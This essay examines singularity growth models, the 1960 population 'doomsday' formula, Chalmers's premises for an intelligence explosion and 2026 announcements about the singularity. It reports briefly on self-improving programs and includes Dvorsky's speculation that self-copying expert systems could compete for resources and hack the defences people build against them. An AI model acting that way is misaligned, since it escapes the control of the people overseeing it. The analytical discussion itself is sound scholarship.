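Kurzweil's published model also stays finite, though perhaps only because of a convenient assumption. Knowledge in the model grows with the help of computing resources, which increase at a steady exponential rate regardless of how much knowledge grows. Sandberg can't see why greater knowledge would not speed up the growth of the resources too. Any such feedback would again make knowledge become infinite at a finite date.

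Small changes to A log A have the same effect. Moravec found that squaring the logarithm restores the singularity, and in Ord's version of this case, A grows roughly as e^(1/x), where x is the time left before the singularity. That function is the textbook example of an essential singularity, the kind Ulam's memoir mentions. A hyperbola has a milder kind, called a pole. The blog post *singularity as phase transition* (2011) suggests that von Neumann may have had a hyperbola in mind, but a hyperbola does not fit the word "essential" if Ulam meant it technically.

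### Improvement in rounds

These equations all treat improvement as continuous, so every tiny gain feeds back at once. Real feedback takes time. Even the howl of a microphone picking up its own loudspeaker rises in steps, and Ord calculates that each step would last about a tenth of a second if the two were 30 metres apart. We can usually ignore steps that short, but not steps that each require designing and training a new AI system, which may take months.

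Suppose each round of improvement takes a year and adds A² to A. Starting from 1, A is 2 after one year, then 6, 42 and 1,806. It is 3,263,442 after five years and has 209 digits after ten. The continuous version of this rule, dA/dt = A², becomes infinite after one year. The yearly version never does, because only finitely many rounds fit before any date and each adds a finite amount. If the length of a round is fixed, no finite gain per round can produce a mathematical singularity.

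The generation time therefore has to shrink, and Ord proves a theorem about how fast. A becomes infinite on a finite date if and only if the generation times add up to a finite total and the gains add up to an infinite one. He names the first condition after Zeno, the Greek philosopher whose paradoxes involve infinitely many steps in a finite time, and calls the second boundlessness. The proof is short. If the generation times have no finite total, only finitely many rounds are complete by any given date, so A is still finite. If the gains have a finite total, A never passes a certain level, however many rounds there are. When both conditions hold, infinitely many rounds finish by a certain date and carry A past every level.

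For infinitely many rounds to fit into a finite time, their lengths must shrink to zero fast enough. If the rounds take 12 months, then 6, 4, 3 and so on (twelve months divided by the number of the round), about 12,400 of them fit into the first ten years, and the number is still finite at every later date. If they take 12 months, then 6, 3, 1.5 and so on, infinitely many fit into two years. The invented forecast above, in which the AI generations after January 2041 follow at intervals of twelve, six and three months, would reach infinitely many generations by January 2043 if the halving never stopped.

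The size of the gains matters much less. If each round takes half as long as the last, adding a single point each time is enough for a singularity, and so is adding 1, then 1/2, then 1/3, and so on. Gains of 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on are too small, because they never add up to more than 2. If the rounds instead take 12, 6, 4, 3 months and so on, even gains that grow faster than any double exponential would not produce a singularity. Ord concludes that we should expect growth to be faster than exponential but not singular by default, though such growth looked like a curiosity in the continuous equations.

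### Solomonoff's model, with and without a floor

Ord illustrates the importance of generation time with a simplified version of a model by Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of AI. Computer speed at first takes two years to double. AI systems then take over the research that produces each doubling, and they run on the computers they improve. After the first doubling they work twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third half a year and the fourth a quarter. Speed is twice the starting level at year 2, four times at year 3, eight times at year 3.5 and sixteen times at year 3.75, and it becomes infinite at year 4.

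Now suppose that no doubling can take less than three months, perhaps because factories need that long to make and test new chips. Nothing changes before year 3.75. The fifth doubling then takes three months instead of six weeks, so at year 4 the speed is 32 times the starting speed rather than infinite. After that, speed doubles four times a year, which is exponential growth of 16-fold a year. It reaches 512 times the starting speed at year 5 and more than 500 million times at year 10. If speed had kept doubling every two years, it would be only 32 times the starting speed at year 10.

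Ord thinks such a floor is very likely. The feedback loops in AI research take very different lengths of time. Developing a successor to the light-based process that prints the most advanced chips might take decades, designing a better training run takes months, and rewriting the software around a finished model can take seconds. The quickest loops affect only a small part of what makes a system good at research, so their gains would probably run out soon if nothing else improved. Ord suggests that growth might start as an exponential at human speed, bend upwards as AI systems take over the work, settle into a much faster exponential at machine speed, and then level off near some ceiling.

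The original model is more gradual. *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985) models the cost of computing as halving every four years while people do all the research, and every two years once the artificial research community is as large as the human one. The date of the "infinity point" depends on how much money is spent on adding machines. Solomonoff gives 4.62, 11.11 and 21.51 years for three levels of spending, each a tenth of the one before. Solving his equation exactly gives slightly shorter times of about 4.5, 11.0 and 21.4 years. He guessed that machines equivalent to ten thousand scientists would cost $100 million in 2025. Spending $10 million a year from then on would lead to the infinity point in about eleven years.

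Solomonoff did not expect this to happen. He wrote that infinities in science usually indicate that the equations are breaking down, but he thought it very likely that the research community would grow at least a hundredfold in those eleven years. That forecast still relies heavily on the last part of the curve. In his equation, the community reaches ten times its original size about fourteen months before the infinity, and a hundred times only about six weeks before it. To get from ten to a hundred, computing would have to become a hundred times cheaper in roughly a year. He says that past improvements in cost depended on radically new technologies, such as the transistor and the integrated circuit, and it is hard to see how industry could introduce several such inventions in one year.

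### How a model can be useful and still fail

Kurzweil also rejected infinity in *The Singularity is Near*, which predicts rates of growth that are "still finite but so extreme" that they appear to tear the fabric of human history. The writer Kevin Kelly criticised the idea of a singularity on an exponential curve, because such a curve looks the same everywhere. Kurzweil (2006) replied in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’* that the metaphor refers to the event horizon around a black hole, and that "discussions of infinity are not relevant". This is a fair account of what he meant, but it more or less concedes that the word is a misnomer, since a black hole's event horizon is not its singularity.

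Ord is not sure anyone in the field believes capability will really become infinite. He defends the models by arguing that they can describe a period of growth accurately before they fail. We already accept this about exponential models. Bacteria in a dish can double every half hour for most of a day, and nobody rejects the calculation because it would eventually give more bacteria than the Earth could hold. In the example with the three-month floor, the model without a floor is exactly right until year 3.75, but it predicts infinite capability at year 4, when the true value is still finite.

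Sandberg describes a paper in which economists apply a stricter test. They count a model of knowledge as plausible only if knowledge never becomes infinite in finite time and never starts from zero at a finite date in the past. Only pure exponential growth, where r equals 1, passes, because higher values of r fail the first condition and lower values fail the second. Sandberg replies that there is no reason to require such an abstract model to hold for all time. His reply seems right, because the test would rule out every other kind of growth before anyone had looked at the data.

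The data may not settle the matter either. Suppose some measure of AI capability grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third. If the growth rate keeps rising by ten points a month, the measure will stay finite at every date, even though the first three months look like the start of a hyperbola. The blow-up condition depends on the whole curve up to infinity, and we observe only part of it. Ord accepts that increasing returns are some evidence for a coming singularity, but he thinks this evidence is limited and would rather see laboratories report their generation times.

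Whether growth is exponential can also depend on what A measures. Chess programs have improved roughly in a straight line on the Elo scale, the standard rating of chess players. But a gain of 400 Elo points multiplies a program's odds against a fixed opponent by ten, so the same progress is exponential if we measure it in odds. The choice of scale has much less effect on whether growth becomes infinite. In the first model in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 1999), each fixed addition to the world's knowledge multiplies the speed of computers by a fixed factor, and computers produce knowledge in proportion to their speed. If knowledge starts at 0 and speed at 1, knowledge is only 4.6 when speed reaches 100. Both still become infinite at the same moment, because knowledge is the logarithm of speed, and the logarithm of a quantity that grows without limit also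 grows without limit.

On some measures, an infinite value would not be remarkable. Engineers measure reliability by the average time between failures, which can also be counted in tasks. A machine that fails once in a hundred tasks scores a hundred, and one that never fails scores infinity, although its success rate is only one percentage point higher. Ord warns that METR's time horizon, which measures the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete, has a similar property. A literal singularity on such a measure is possible, but we would learn little from it about intelligence in general.

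### The population forecast for 13 November 2026

The best historical test of a formula that reaches infinity on a finite date concerns human population. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" in *Science*. According to IBTimes UK's *'Another Doomsday?'* (2026), they collected 24 estimates of the world's population over about two thousand years and argued that people differ from other animals because they communicate and cooperate. Crowding slows growth in most species, but a larger human population might be better at overcoming hazards and producing food, and so might grow faster.

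Their formula gives the population as 179 billion divided by the number of years left until late 2026, with that number of years raised to the power 0.99. The exponent is so close to 1 that it changes most of the results by only a few per cent. In 1960 there were 66.87 years left, which gives 2.8 billion people. The population becomes infinite when no years are left. Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* restates the model as a growth equation in which r is about 2, so it is the hyperbola from the start of this section with people in place of machine capability. Each doubling takes about half of the remaining time.

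The formula fitted the 24 estimates with a typical error of about 7%. Von Foerster and his colleagues calculated that Charlemagne could have used the same method to predict the date to within 300 years and Napoleon to within 30. They put the margin of their own prediction at about five and a half years. They also ran the formula backwards and found that the population would have been a single person about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed, so it was clear from the beginning that the formula could hold only for a limited period.

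A model by the economist Michael Kremer, which Sandberg summarises, may partly explain why the fit was so good. More people produce more inventions, and better technology allows the land to feed more people. If income per person stays at subsistence level, these two effects together make the population grow at a rate proportional to its square, which is the case r = 2.

The formula's results and approximate actual populations, in billions, compare as follows:

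| Year | Formula | Actual population |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1987 | 4.7 | 5.0 |
| 1998 | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| Start of 2026 | 205 | 8.3 |

For more than thirty years, the forecast did well. The follow-ups Stuart Umpleby lists on his website include a 1975 article in *Science*, "Is Doomsday on Target?", and one from 1987, "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". IBTimes UK reports that the equation came closer than many demographic projections in the 1970s and 1980s, and that the population began to fall behind it around 1993. Willms still has the population ahead in 1994, but the disagreement is minor, since the formula gives 5.6 billion for that year and the actual figure was almost the same.

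Sandberg dates the failure much earlier, to about 1970, probably because the growth rate fell below the formula's prediction long before the total population did. The formula requires the growth rate to keep rising, from 1.5% a year in 1960 to 2.7% in 1990 and 5.9% in 2010. The actual rate peaked at a little over 2% in the 1960s and then fell. The total stayed above the curve for another two decades because the population had started slightly above it and at first grew faster than the formula required.

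The physics blog post *End of the world in 2026?* attributes the slowdown in population growth to limits on resources, which the formula leaves out. Origo's *Két hét múlva világvége?* (2026) points out that the population had grown because medicine, hygiene and better food kept more children alive, not because people were having more of them. As fewer children died, and as contraception and city life spread, families became smaller. Origo's explanation fits the timing better, because birth rates fell in rich countries with plenty of food. Origo also reports that the United Nations expects the population to peak at 10.3 billion in 2084, whereas the formula has the population passing that number in 2009.

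Even if families had stayed large, biology would have stopped the population from following the formula to its infinite date. Under the formula, the population would double in less than nine months from May 2025, so every woman and girl alive would have had to bear twins within the length of one pregnancy. This is the human case of Ord's minimum generation time. Sandberg mentions a later model in which growth is still proportional to the square of population, but which accounts for the limits of human reproduction. In that model, the population never becomes infinite, and growth starts to slow around 2000.

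TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) reported that von Foerster did not really believe in the infinity and was using the equation to get attention. His paper recommended cutting the birth rate to about half its level at the time, and IBTimes UK puts today's rate at slightly less than half that of 1960. The formula implied that growth would have to leave the curve before November 2026, but not when or why. The date was also less certain than the paper's margin of error suggested, since the physics blog finds that an infinity around 2100, with a slightly different exponent, also fits the data reasonably well.

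This history counts against Felten's remark that virtually nothing grows faster than exponentially. In a comment below his post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano notes that the population once grew by 0.001% a year, then by 0.01%, 0.1% and 1%, and that almost every measure of human output sped up in a similar way over the long run. Christiano agrees that growth rates can't rise forever, but asks whether we have already reached the limits of technology or whether economic growth could still rise to 10% or even 100% a year. He thinks most people would call such a large increase in the growth rate a singularity, even though nothing in it is infinite.

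## The argument for an intelligence explosion, premise by premise

Nothing has to become infinite for an intelligence explosion to happen, and we can state the argument for one without using the word "singularity" at all. The most careful statement is by the philosopher David Chalmers, who in 2010 turned Good's short passage about machines that design better machines into numbered premises. He uses three labels. AI is a machine at least as intelligent as an average human. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The argument runs:

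1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, so his timeline is far more cautious than Vinge's or Kurzweil's. Every line of the argument also includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a ban or lack of interest. He does not count everything that might prevent superintelligence as a defeater, because that would make the conclusion nearly trivial.

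After hearing Chalmers present the argument, the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci complained on the website of the think tank IEET that Chalmers refused to define AI, AI+ or AI++. The 2010 paper does define them, but its comparison with a mouse gives only a rough idea of how far AI++ exceeds human intelligence and doesn't specify what we should measure.

The premises entail the conclusion, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. Many critics haven't said which one they reject. The *Journal of Consciousness Studies* published 26 responses to Chalmers's paper, and in his 2012 reply he counts about seven of the contributors as wholehearted sceptics, of whom only three engage with the premises in detail.

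### Human-level AI

Chalmers supports the first premise mainly with brain emulation. He treats the brain as a machine, a system of parts that interact according to laws. If we can eventually simulate it closely enough to reproduce roughly what it does, the simulation will behave like a person, which is enough to count as AI. John Searle objects that such a simulation might have no mind. Chalmers avoids the objection by measuring intelligence only by behaviour, since a machine whose output looked superintelligent would transform the world whether or not it understood anything. Roger Penrose holds that the brain relies on quantum processes that no ordinary computer can carry out. Chalmers replies that engineers could then build a machine that uses the same processes. An opponent could still hold that a non-physical mind steers the brain in ways no machine could copy, but there is little evidence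 for this.

Chalmers's other argument is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have it, should be able to do so much faster. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom raised a good objection. Even if evolution almost never leads to intelligence, everyone who asks how easily it evolves lives on one of the few planets where it did. Our own existence is therefore weak evidence that intelligence is easy to produce. Octopuses are better evidence, because their intelligence evolved separately from ours. Chalmers accepted enough of this objection to make the evolutionary argument secondary.

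In 2010 he thought human-level AI more likely than not before 2100, but said he would be surprised to see it within three decades. AI researchers now expect it sooner than they did then. The research group AI Impacts has asked people who publish at leading AI venues when machines will do every task better and more cheaply than humans. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that they gave a 50% chance of this by 2061 in the 2016 round and by 2047 in the 2023 round. In the latest round, carried out in December 2024 and published in September 2026, the date was 2042. These dates depend heavily on the question. When AI Impacts asked instead when machines could automate every occupation, the date was 2098, although machines that do every task better and more cheaply could presumably do every job.

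Some researchers think the first premise has already come true. Cybernews polled 103 researchers in October 2026. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 22.3% said that AI as capable as a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks already exists, and only 3.9% thought nobody could ever build it.

### From human-level AI to something better

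Whether AI leads to AI+ depends on how people build the AI. Chalmers calls a method extendible if engineers can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. Ordinary human reproduction is not extendible, because doing it better does not produce more intelligent children. Brain emulation may not be either, because a more accurate copy of a brain would not be more intelligent than the original. Machine learning probably is extendible, because engineers can improve the learning algorithm or train the system for longer. Today's leading AI systems are built with machine learning, so this premise is easier to defend now than in 2010.

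The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that no method extends without limit. Chalmers replied that a small extension is enough, because AI+ only has to pass the best human. Anyone denying the premise would have to hold that human intelligence lies almost exactly at the limit of what is possible or of what humans can build, and either would be a remarkable coincidence.

Kevin Kelly made a more basic objection in a 2017 essay, denying that intelligence is a single quantity by which we can rank minds. A squirrel can remember where it hid thousands of nuts, and a pocket calculator beats everyone at arithmetic, but neither is above or below us on a common scale. If no such scale exists, "more intelligent than the most intelligent human" has no clear meaning, and the second and third premises don't either.

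Chalmers already had a version of the argument that uses two capacities, G and H, instead of intelligence. G is any capacity that amplifies itself, so that a system with more of it is at least proportionately better at creating systems with G. H is a capacity we care about for its own sake. Suppose G is programming ability and H is the ability to solve scientific problems. If we can build a system that programs better than we do, and better programmers build proportionately better programmers, then programming ability will explode. If large enough gains in programming ability improve scientific ability, then scientific ability will explode too.

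This version answers the charge that the argument is meaningless, but Kelly could accept it and still doubt that H keeps rising as G rises. A superhuman programmer might be no better than we are at diplomacy. Chalmers admits that how strongly such capacities are correlated is an open question, and he finds a correlation more plausible for science than for happiness. He adds that the programmer would not need to be a good diplomat if it could build a system that was.

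### Whether better designers make proportionately better designs

The third premise depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, the assumption that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Suppose that a machine is 10% more intelligent than its designer, and can therefore design a machine that is 10% more intelligent again. Starting from human level, 49 such rounds are enough to reach AI++ if that means a hundred times human intelligence, a figure Chalmers uses as an example. If the gains instead halve each time, from 10% to 5%, 2.5% and so on, the machines go on improving forever but never become more than about 21% more intelligent than the original designer.

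Halving is an extreme case. If each gain is only 5% smaller than the last (10%, then 9.5%, then 9.03%), the machines level off at about seven times the starting level. If each is 2% smaller, they pass a hundred times the starting level, though only after 144 rounds. A critic must therefore show that returns diminish quickly, not just that they diminish. Defenders of the premise must show that the rounds are short enough, because "soon after" means within decades. At a steady gain of 10% per round, a hundredfold gain in thirty years requires each round to last no more than a little over seven months.

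Chalmers gives little evidence for the proportionality thesis. He remarks that a relatively small difference in design capacity, such as that between Turing and an average person, determined whether someone could design a computer or nothing of importance. Thorstad (2024) makes two objections to this example in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. It is a single observation from the first years of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it can't show that returns stay high over dozens of rounds. It also confuses intelligence with skill at design, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design a computer. Both objections seem right. In 2012, Chalmers had regretted that none of the 26 responses focused on the thesis, because he thought his argument's success might depend largely on it.

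At a discussion in Berkeley, a teacher in the audience offered what may be a parody of the argument. Teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. One reason to doubt this is that a pupil's brain has limited capacity, however good the lessons are. Anyone who defends the argument for machines should be able to explain why machines are different. The obvious answer is that an AI system can redesign the learner.

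Thorstad also argues that returns will diminish. He compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the fish that are easiest to catch go first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs, but by the 2000s the same amount led to less than one. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteenfold, and Moore's law continued only because the industry put far more people and money into it. Thorstad argues that the difficulty comes from the problems rather than the people working on them, so AIs doing research would face it too.

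Yudkowsky had suggested an answer in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). People developed agriculture, science and computing with much the same brains. They could not use the gains to give themselves larger brains, faster neurons or better algorithms for thinking, but an AI system could use such gains to improve its own equivalents.

Thorstad's semiconductor figures show how much this could matter. Doubling every two years from 1971 to 2014 multiplies the number of transistors on a chip by about three million. If the researchers had been programs running on those chips, and every doubling had also doubled their number, the research workforce would have grown three-millionfold, while the effort required for each doubling grew only eighteenfold. Ideas can therefore become much harder to find without preventing an explosion. This calculation overstates the case for an explosion,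 because semiconductor research also needs factories and money, and millions of programs would duplicate much of one another's work. Drug research would benefit far less, since a clinical trial takes months or years however many researchers there are.

Thorstad adds that exponential increases in computing power have brought at best linear improvements in chess, Go, weather prediction and protein folding. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because whether an improvement is linear depends on the scale used to measure it, such as Elo ratings for chess programs. Chalmers's argument has the same problem. He concedes that if it succeeds on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled version of that measure, such as its logarithm. He therefore limits the argument to measures that roughly fit our ordinary judgements of intelligence, though those judgements offer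 little guidance about minds far more intelligent than ours.

### Yudkowsky's three cases

Yudkowsky treats the disagreement as one about k, the number of further improvements each improvement leads to. He describes three cases and presents the sceptics' position fairly.

In an "intelligence fizzle", k is below one. For many problems in computer science, each further improvement in performance takes exponentially more computing power, so an effort of w returns only log(w). If an AI system puts 1,000 units of effort into improving itself, it gets back about 6.908 units. If it adds those to its effort and tries again, it gets back 6.915, and further rounds hardly change the return. With returns like these, a million copies of von Neumann would achieve only slightly more than one copy.

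In an "intelligence combustion", k is slightly above one, as Yudkowsky thinks it has been for the world economy. AI systems gradually take over more of the economy's mental work, and growth speeds up. Robin Hanson, whose views Yudkowsky has in mind here, predicts that the economy would take between a month and a year to double. Even at that speed, no single machine would get far ahead of the rest.

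The intelligence explosion requires k to be well above one and improvements to follow each other quickly. Yudkowsky illustrates the role of speed with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi started in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 more, and the reaction doubled in strength every two minutes. Growth was this slow because it depended on the 0.6% of neutrons that atoms release after a delay. If the immediate neutrons alone had produced the same factor of 1.0006, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. For an AI system, rewriting its software or acquiring more servers would be like the immediate neutrons, while gains that require a new chip factory would be like the delayed ones. An explosive loop would have to sustain itself on the quick gains alone, at least at first.

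Yudkowsky bases his claim that k could be high partly on human evolution. Going from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as going from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so better brains do not seem to have become exponentially harder to produce. He calls this version of the argument incredibly oversimplified. Thorstad's complaint about the Turing example also applies here, because the fossils cover only the range from apes to people, and the third premise concerns minds beyond it.

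Programs that improve themselves already exist. The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, discusses the Darwin Gödel Machine, a program that proposes and tests changes to itself, including changes that make it better at making further changes. In Yudkowsky's terms, such results show that k is above zero, but Klainerman points out that they do not by themselves demonstrate a self-sustaining acceleration of general intelligence.

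### Limits that thinking cannot remove

Jeff Hawkins, who designed the PalmPilot and later turned to brain research, rejects the idea of an intelligence explosion because there are limits to how large and fast computers can be. He argues that a computer that could design faster computers would speed up progress for a while, but we would end up in the same place, only a bit sooner. Chalmers agrees that physics sets limits but sees little reason to think that human minds are anywhere near them. Hawkins also concedes that we would reach the limit sooner, and an intelligence explosion is partly a claim about speed. If the limit is far above human intelligence and machines reach it in twenty years instead of two thousand, Chalmers's conclusion is true.

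Bottlenecks are a more serious problem because they could slow the loop long before it reaches any ultimate limit. Thorstad notes that if engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a process but not the rest, the whole can become at most ten times faster. Making better hardware involves mining materials, building factories and generating electricity, and he doubts that all of these could become thousands of times more efficient overnight.

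*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) studies one such bottleneck, the time that experiments take. In the model, a researcher tests hypotheses from a pool one at a time. With probability p, which stands for intelligence, the researcher picks the best hypothesis available. Otherwise the pick is random and is useful with probability q, the share of useful hypotheses in the pool. The chance of a useful pick is therefore p + (1 − p)q.

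A perfect researcher, with p = 1, always chooses well. If a tenth of the pool is useful, a researcher with p = 0.1 chooses well 19% of the time, so the perfect one is about five times faster. If only a hundredth is useful, the advantage rises to about nine times, and it can never exceed ten. Even the perfect researcher has to wait for the tests. In Luuk's simulations, this researcher finished in 9.4 units of time when tests were quick, but needed 902 when each test took a hundred times as long.

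Much of this result follows from Luuk's assumption that intelligence helps only with choosing the next hypothesis. A better scientist might also think of a hypothesis that isn't in the pool, or replace a test that takes a year with one that takes a day. The difference between quick and slow tests still matters, though. Luuk accepts that purely digital work has much weaker bottlenecks, and much of the work of improving AI software is digital. In Chalmers's terms, G could be programming ability, and it could explode while an H such as the ability to cure diseases rises much more slowly because patients take time to recover.

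Chalmers thought the most likely defeaters were motivational. Governments might ban the research, or an AI+ might be intelligent enough to realise that creating its successor was not in its interest. When he discussed a ban with cadets and staff at West Point, they agreed that the United States would not impose one, since a foreign power might then build the machine first.

Chalmers also counts shortages of energy and money as defeaters, which makes the argument harder to refute but less informative. If a shortage of chips prevented an AI+ from building anything better, all three premises could be true without superintelligence ever arriving. He admits that the line between lacking a capacity and lacking the resources to use it is blurry. Thorstad's bottlenecks mostly fall on that line. They weaken a forecast that superintelligence will come much more than they weaken the claim that it would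 come if nothing got in the way.

### How AI researchers have judged the argument

Chalmers complained in 2010 that academics had largely ignored the idea. In September 2026, Chan, Winter and colleagues published *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* Its authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. The question has become respectable, but researchers do not necessarily accept the argument.

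In 2016, AI Impacts asked researchers how likely the argument was to be broadly correct. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that 12% thought this quite likely, 17% likely, 21% about as likely as not, 24% unlikely and 26% quite unlikely. Half of them therefore gave the argument at least roughly even odds.

The survey described to them a future in which AI systems do nearly all research and development, and asked about the claim that the resulting feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster in less than five years. This claim differs from Chalmers's premises in that it is bolder about speed, since he allows decades, and does not mention superintelligence. Another answer from 2016 suggests that many of the doubts were about speed. The median respondent gave a 20% chance that technological progress would increase dramatically within two years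 of machines outdoing people at every task, but an 80% chance within thirty years.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), which covers the 2023 round, reports a median answer of "about even" (41–60%) on the explosion argument, the same as in the two earlier rounds. Over the seven years spanned by the three rounds, the expected date for machines that outdo people at every task moved fourteen years closer. Researchers became more confident that Chalmers's first premise would soon be true, but not noticeably more confident in the feedback loop. The surveys may give too little weight to opinion inside AI companies, however. Portfolio reports that only 10% of those invited to the latest round responded, and that researchers at the leading companies are probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts samples.

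In its poll, Cybernews asked about recursive self-improvement, which it defined as a system helping to create a better version of itself that can continue the process with little human intervention. Playtech reports that 26.2% thought this capability already exists, 21.4% expected it within two years and 2.9% said it would never come. The poll had only 103 respondents, so these percentages are rough. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that 69.6% in the same poll thought superintelligence would require a technological breakthrough. Someone can consistently believe that recursive self-improvement is here or near and that superintelligence needs a breakthrough, if they expect the loop's gains to run out before superintelligence or expect the machines to make the breakthrough themselves. Only the second expectation supports Chalmers's third premise.

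## The charge that the word is too vague, tested on the announcements of 2026

Cybernews could ask researchers whether recursive self-improvement already exists because it had defined the term for them. If it had asked instead whether the singularity had begun, someone thinking of Kurzweil's merger of humans with machines and someone thinking of fast progress in software could have given opposite answers while agreeing on all the facts. The complaint that the word is too vague is at least as old as the 1998 email discussion, and it became more pressing in 2026, when several technology company leaders announced that the singularity was near or had arrived.

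Critics who call the word too vague argue that speakers use "singularity" for claims that don't entail one another, and seldom say which one they mean. Two people may therefore agree that the singularity has begun while holding incompatible beliefs, or disagree only about the word. They add that no observation can prove the announcement false, because the speaker can switch to another claim. If AI systems fail to improve themselves, the speaker can say they meant only that progress was fast, and if progress then slows, that they meant there was no way back.

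Sandberg's nine meanings show that people use the word differently, but the rest of the argument depends on what speakers do with it. It also matters whether the fault is vagueness or ambiguity. A word is vague if its meaning has no sharp boundary, as with "tall", and ambiguous if it has several meanings, as with "bank". Vagueness alone does little harm. Historians can't name the day the Industrial Revolution began, but they agree that it had not begun in 1600 and was well under way by 1850. Ambiguity does more harm, though a speaker can usually remove it with one sentence of explanation.

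### Naam and Dvorsky agree to drop the word

In 2014 Erik Sofge wrote in *Popular Science* that the singularity was a matter of faith drawn from science fiction, and described Ramez Naam as a "Singularity skeptic". George Dvorsky, who wrote about the future for the website io9, took offence at the article and invited Naam to debate. In *Is It Time to Give Up on the Singularity?*, the two agreed on more than Sofge's label suggested.

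Naam fully believes that machines more intelligent than humans are possible, whether people design them or upload human minds to computers. He thinks enthusiasts greatly underestimate the difficulty, since most work in AI at the time had nothing to do with general reasoning. He also objects to the word "singularity", which to him means a value that jumps to infinity. He argues that being twice as intelligent as a human would not let a machine make itself infinitely intelligent.

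Dvorsky replies that no one is claiming infinity. He expects a rise from zero to something "pretty damned high" fairly quickly. He doesn't think this requires a humanlike mind. He imagines a growing population of narrow but powerful expert systems, some of which improve or copy themselves and compete for resources faster than people can follow.

Naam answers that we should then stop using the word. He says that people mean very different things by it and that this conversation is already an example of the confusion. He also dislikes its almost religious tone, which leads people to offer the singularity as the answer to illness, climate change or poverty. He calls the term "very vague, very loaded" and thinks it encourages sloppy and even magical reasoning.

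Dvorsky largely gives in. He had understood the word to mean a blind spot in our predictions about greater-than-human machine intelligence, by analogy with a black hole's event horizon. He thinks the word is acceptable if everyone keeps to that definition, but it has picked up so many other meanings that he would now replace it with more descriptive terms, which delights Naam. One of his reasons, that the word describes what we don't know rather than what we do know, is odd because a name for a blind spot should describe what we don't know.

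Dvorsky also provides better evidence for Naam's complaint than Naam does. In his opening remarks he treats the singularity as another name for the intelligence explosion, the term he says he prefers. In his last reply he treats it as a barrier to prediction. These are different claims, since people might correctly forecast an explosion, but he does not seem to notice the change.

They still disagreed about what self-improving programs could do, not about the word. Naam doubts that such programs would take off quickly, because for many problems exponentially more computing power brings roughly linear progress. He points out that corporations, which he regards as semi-autonomous superhuman intelligences, work hard at their own growth and have never taken off. People have also built filters and firewalls against spam and malware. Dvorsky is undecided about a fast takeoff, but he thinks a superintelligent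 system could hack or reverse-engineer these defences.

The supposed believer and sceptic therefore differed mainly over difficulty, speed and defences. This supports the part of the charge about apparent disagreement but not the part about evidence, because evidence can bear on all three questions once someone has named them.

The software engineer Grady Booch has complained about the word's "emotional and historic baggage". That is a different problem from vagueness, since a well-defined word can still carry baggage.

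### What the speakers of 2026 announced

Elon Musk has announced the singularity repeatedly. In February 2025, as Klainerman notes, he said that we were "on the event horizon of the singularity". Early in 2026, he declared that "we have entered the Singularity" and that 2026 was its year (Electrek, 2026). According to *Elon Musk warns a new social network where AI agents talk* (Ma, 2026), by the start of February he was calling Moltbook, a network on which AI programs post messages to one another, the beginning of the singularity. In July he wrote again that we were in it. If we had already entered the singularity in January, it could hardly have begun in February, unless the word had changed its meaning or never had a definite one.

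Musk did explain the term in January, on a podcast with Peter Diamandis. LaPresse (2026) quotes him as calling the singularity "a point of no return, similar to an event horizon", and reports his view that AI is growing exponentially through better algorithms, chips and data. Vinge had compared the singularity to a black hole because we cannot see inside one, but Musk's point is that nothing can come back out. The adoption of farming required no superhuman mind, yet it was arguably a point of no return too, because hunting could not have fed the larger population that farming produced.

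Later that month, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, Musk predicted that AI would surpass any individual human by the end of 2026, or 2027 at the latest, and all of humanity together by about 2030 or 2031, PPC Land reports. By his own reckoning, no superhuman machine existed when he announced the singularity. Electrek notes that he had earlier predicted artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across the range of intellectual work, by 2025. Forecasts like these can be proved wrong, but his announcement of the singularity can't be in the same way, because he tied it to no particular event.

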